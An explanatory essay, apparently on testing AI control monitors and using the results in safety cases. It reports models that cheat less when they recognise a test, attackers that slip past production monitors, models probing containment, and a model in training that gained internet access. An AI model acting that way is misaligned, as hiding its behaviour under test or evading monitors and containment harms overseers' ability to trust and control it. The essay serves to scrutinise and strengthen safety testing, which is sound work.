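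Changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same can help separate the explanations. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with two other Claude models in a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but it suggests that Fable 5.2's good behaviour depends partly on whether it thinks it is being tested. It doesn't show how much of the difference between the models without the added sentence came from Fable 5.2 recognising the test on its own.

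Opus 5.5's attack rate in the institute's exercises is already zero, so telling it about the test would reveal nothing. The tester would instead have to make the test harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues have produced test transcripts that models could not reliably tell from real deployment. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked in exercises it believed were real, better training would be the more likely explanation for its good behaviour. If the attacks returned, its earlier good behaviour must have depended on recognising the test.

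A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so that reasoning alone isn't enough to show what it believed. Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition inside its models. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% of Opus 5's. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

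Models can also attack more because they think nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such attacks as important evidence. That advice is sensible because Mythos 5 dismissed a real person as part of a simulation.

A control test assumes that the deployed model would attack, so it largely avoids the question of what the model would choose to do. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested. Control tests only partly meet this description, because an AI attacker that recognises a test of a monitor can still hold back.

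### How the results enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how industries such as aerospace and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as aviation's is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

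For the coding-agent monitor, the main claim might be that the agent can't get a harmful change into the company's software before someone stops it. The developer would support this with narrower claims:

1. The monitor flags almost every attack by the stand-in.
2. The stand-in is at least as dangerous as the deployed agent.
3. The agent can't act without the monitor seeing it.
4. Staff respond to alarms quickly enough.

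The attack success rate supports only the first claim. To support the second, the developer needs evidence for each of the four premises, such as a comparison of the two models' coding skills, a list of what each model could read, and the share of known weaknesses that the stand-in found.

*Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf et al., 2026) reported that production monitors failed to block over 55% of a model attacker's attempts in an experimental setting. A successful attack like this counts against any safety case that relies on such a monitor alone, even if nobody shows that the attacker tried its hardest. The developer could reply that the attacker had an advantage the deployed agent lacks, or that another safeguard would have prevented the harm, but would need evidence for either reply.

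According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company's strongest models continually test its containment. These attackers should be about as capable as the models it has to contain, so the main doubt is whether they try their hardest. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found weaknesses, which is some evidence that they were trying but doesn't show that they reported everything they found.

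The September guidelines also say how people should challenge the argument. 卜淑情's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a "dissent report" in which someone else on the team looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders from research and safety, each of whom can veto the run. The guidelines also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and to give auditors enough access to check the argument.

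If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on it. OpenAI was in the middle of such a pause when it published the guidelines. On 20 September, a model in training had gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. In a safety case, this episode would support the claim that the monitor detects such behaviour, but count against the claims that the containment holds and that staff can stop a run quickly.

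### Questions for an outside reviewer

OpenAI already has some outside partners review how it evaluates and interprets risk, as well as others who test its models. A reviewer in this position should ask which attacker the developer used, why, and whether the deployed model is newer or has had training that the attacker lacks. The developer should also say which future changes to the agent would require a new test, because otherwise the safety case may become outdated without anyone noticing.

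The reviewer should judge the attacker's effort by asking how many known weaknesses it found and by reading a random sample of its failures, including its reasoning. The reviewer should also find out whether the attacker could choose when to attack, what the deployed agent might know that the attacker did not, and whether the developer had already used the attacker's attacks to improve the monitor.

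The developer should be able to say what attack success rate would have led it to reject the monitor, and show that it chose this figure before the test. The reviewer can also ask for a few days to run a different attacker against the same monitor, with the same access and budget. If that attacker often gets through, the developer will need another argument for deployment.
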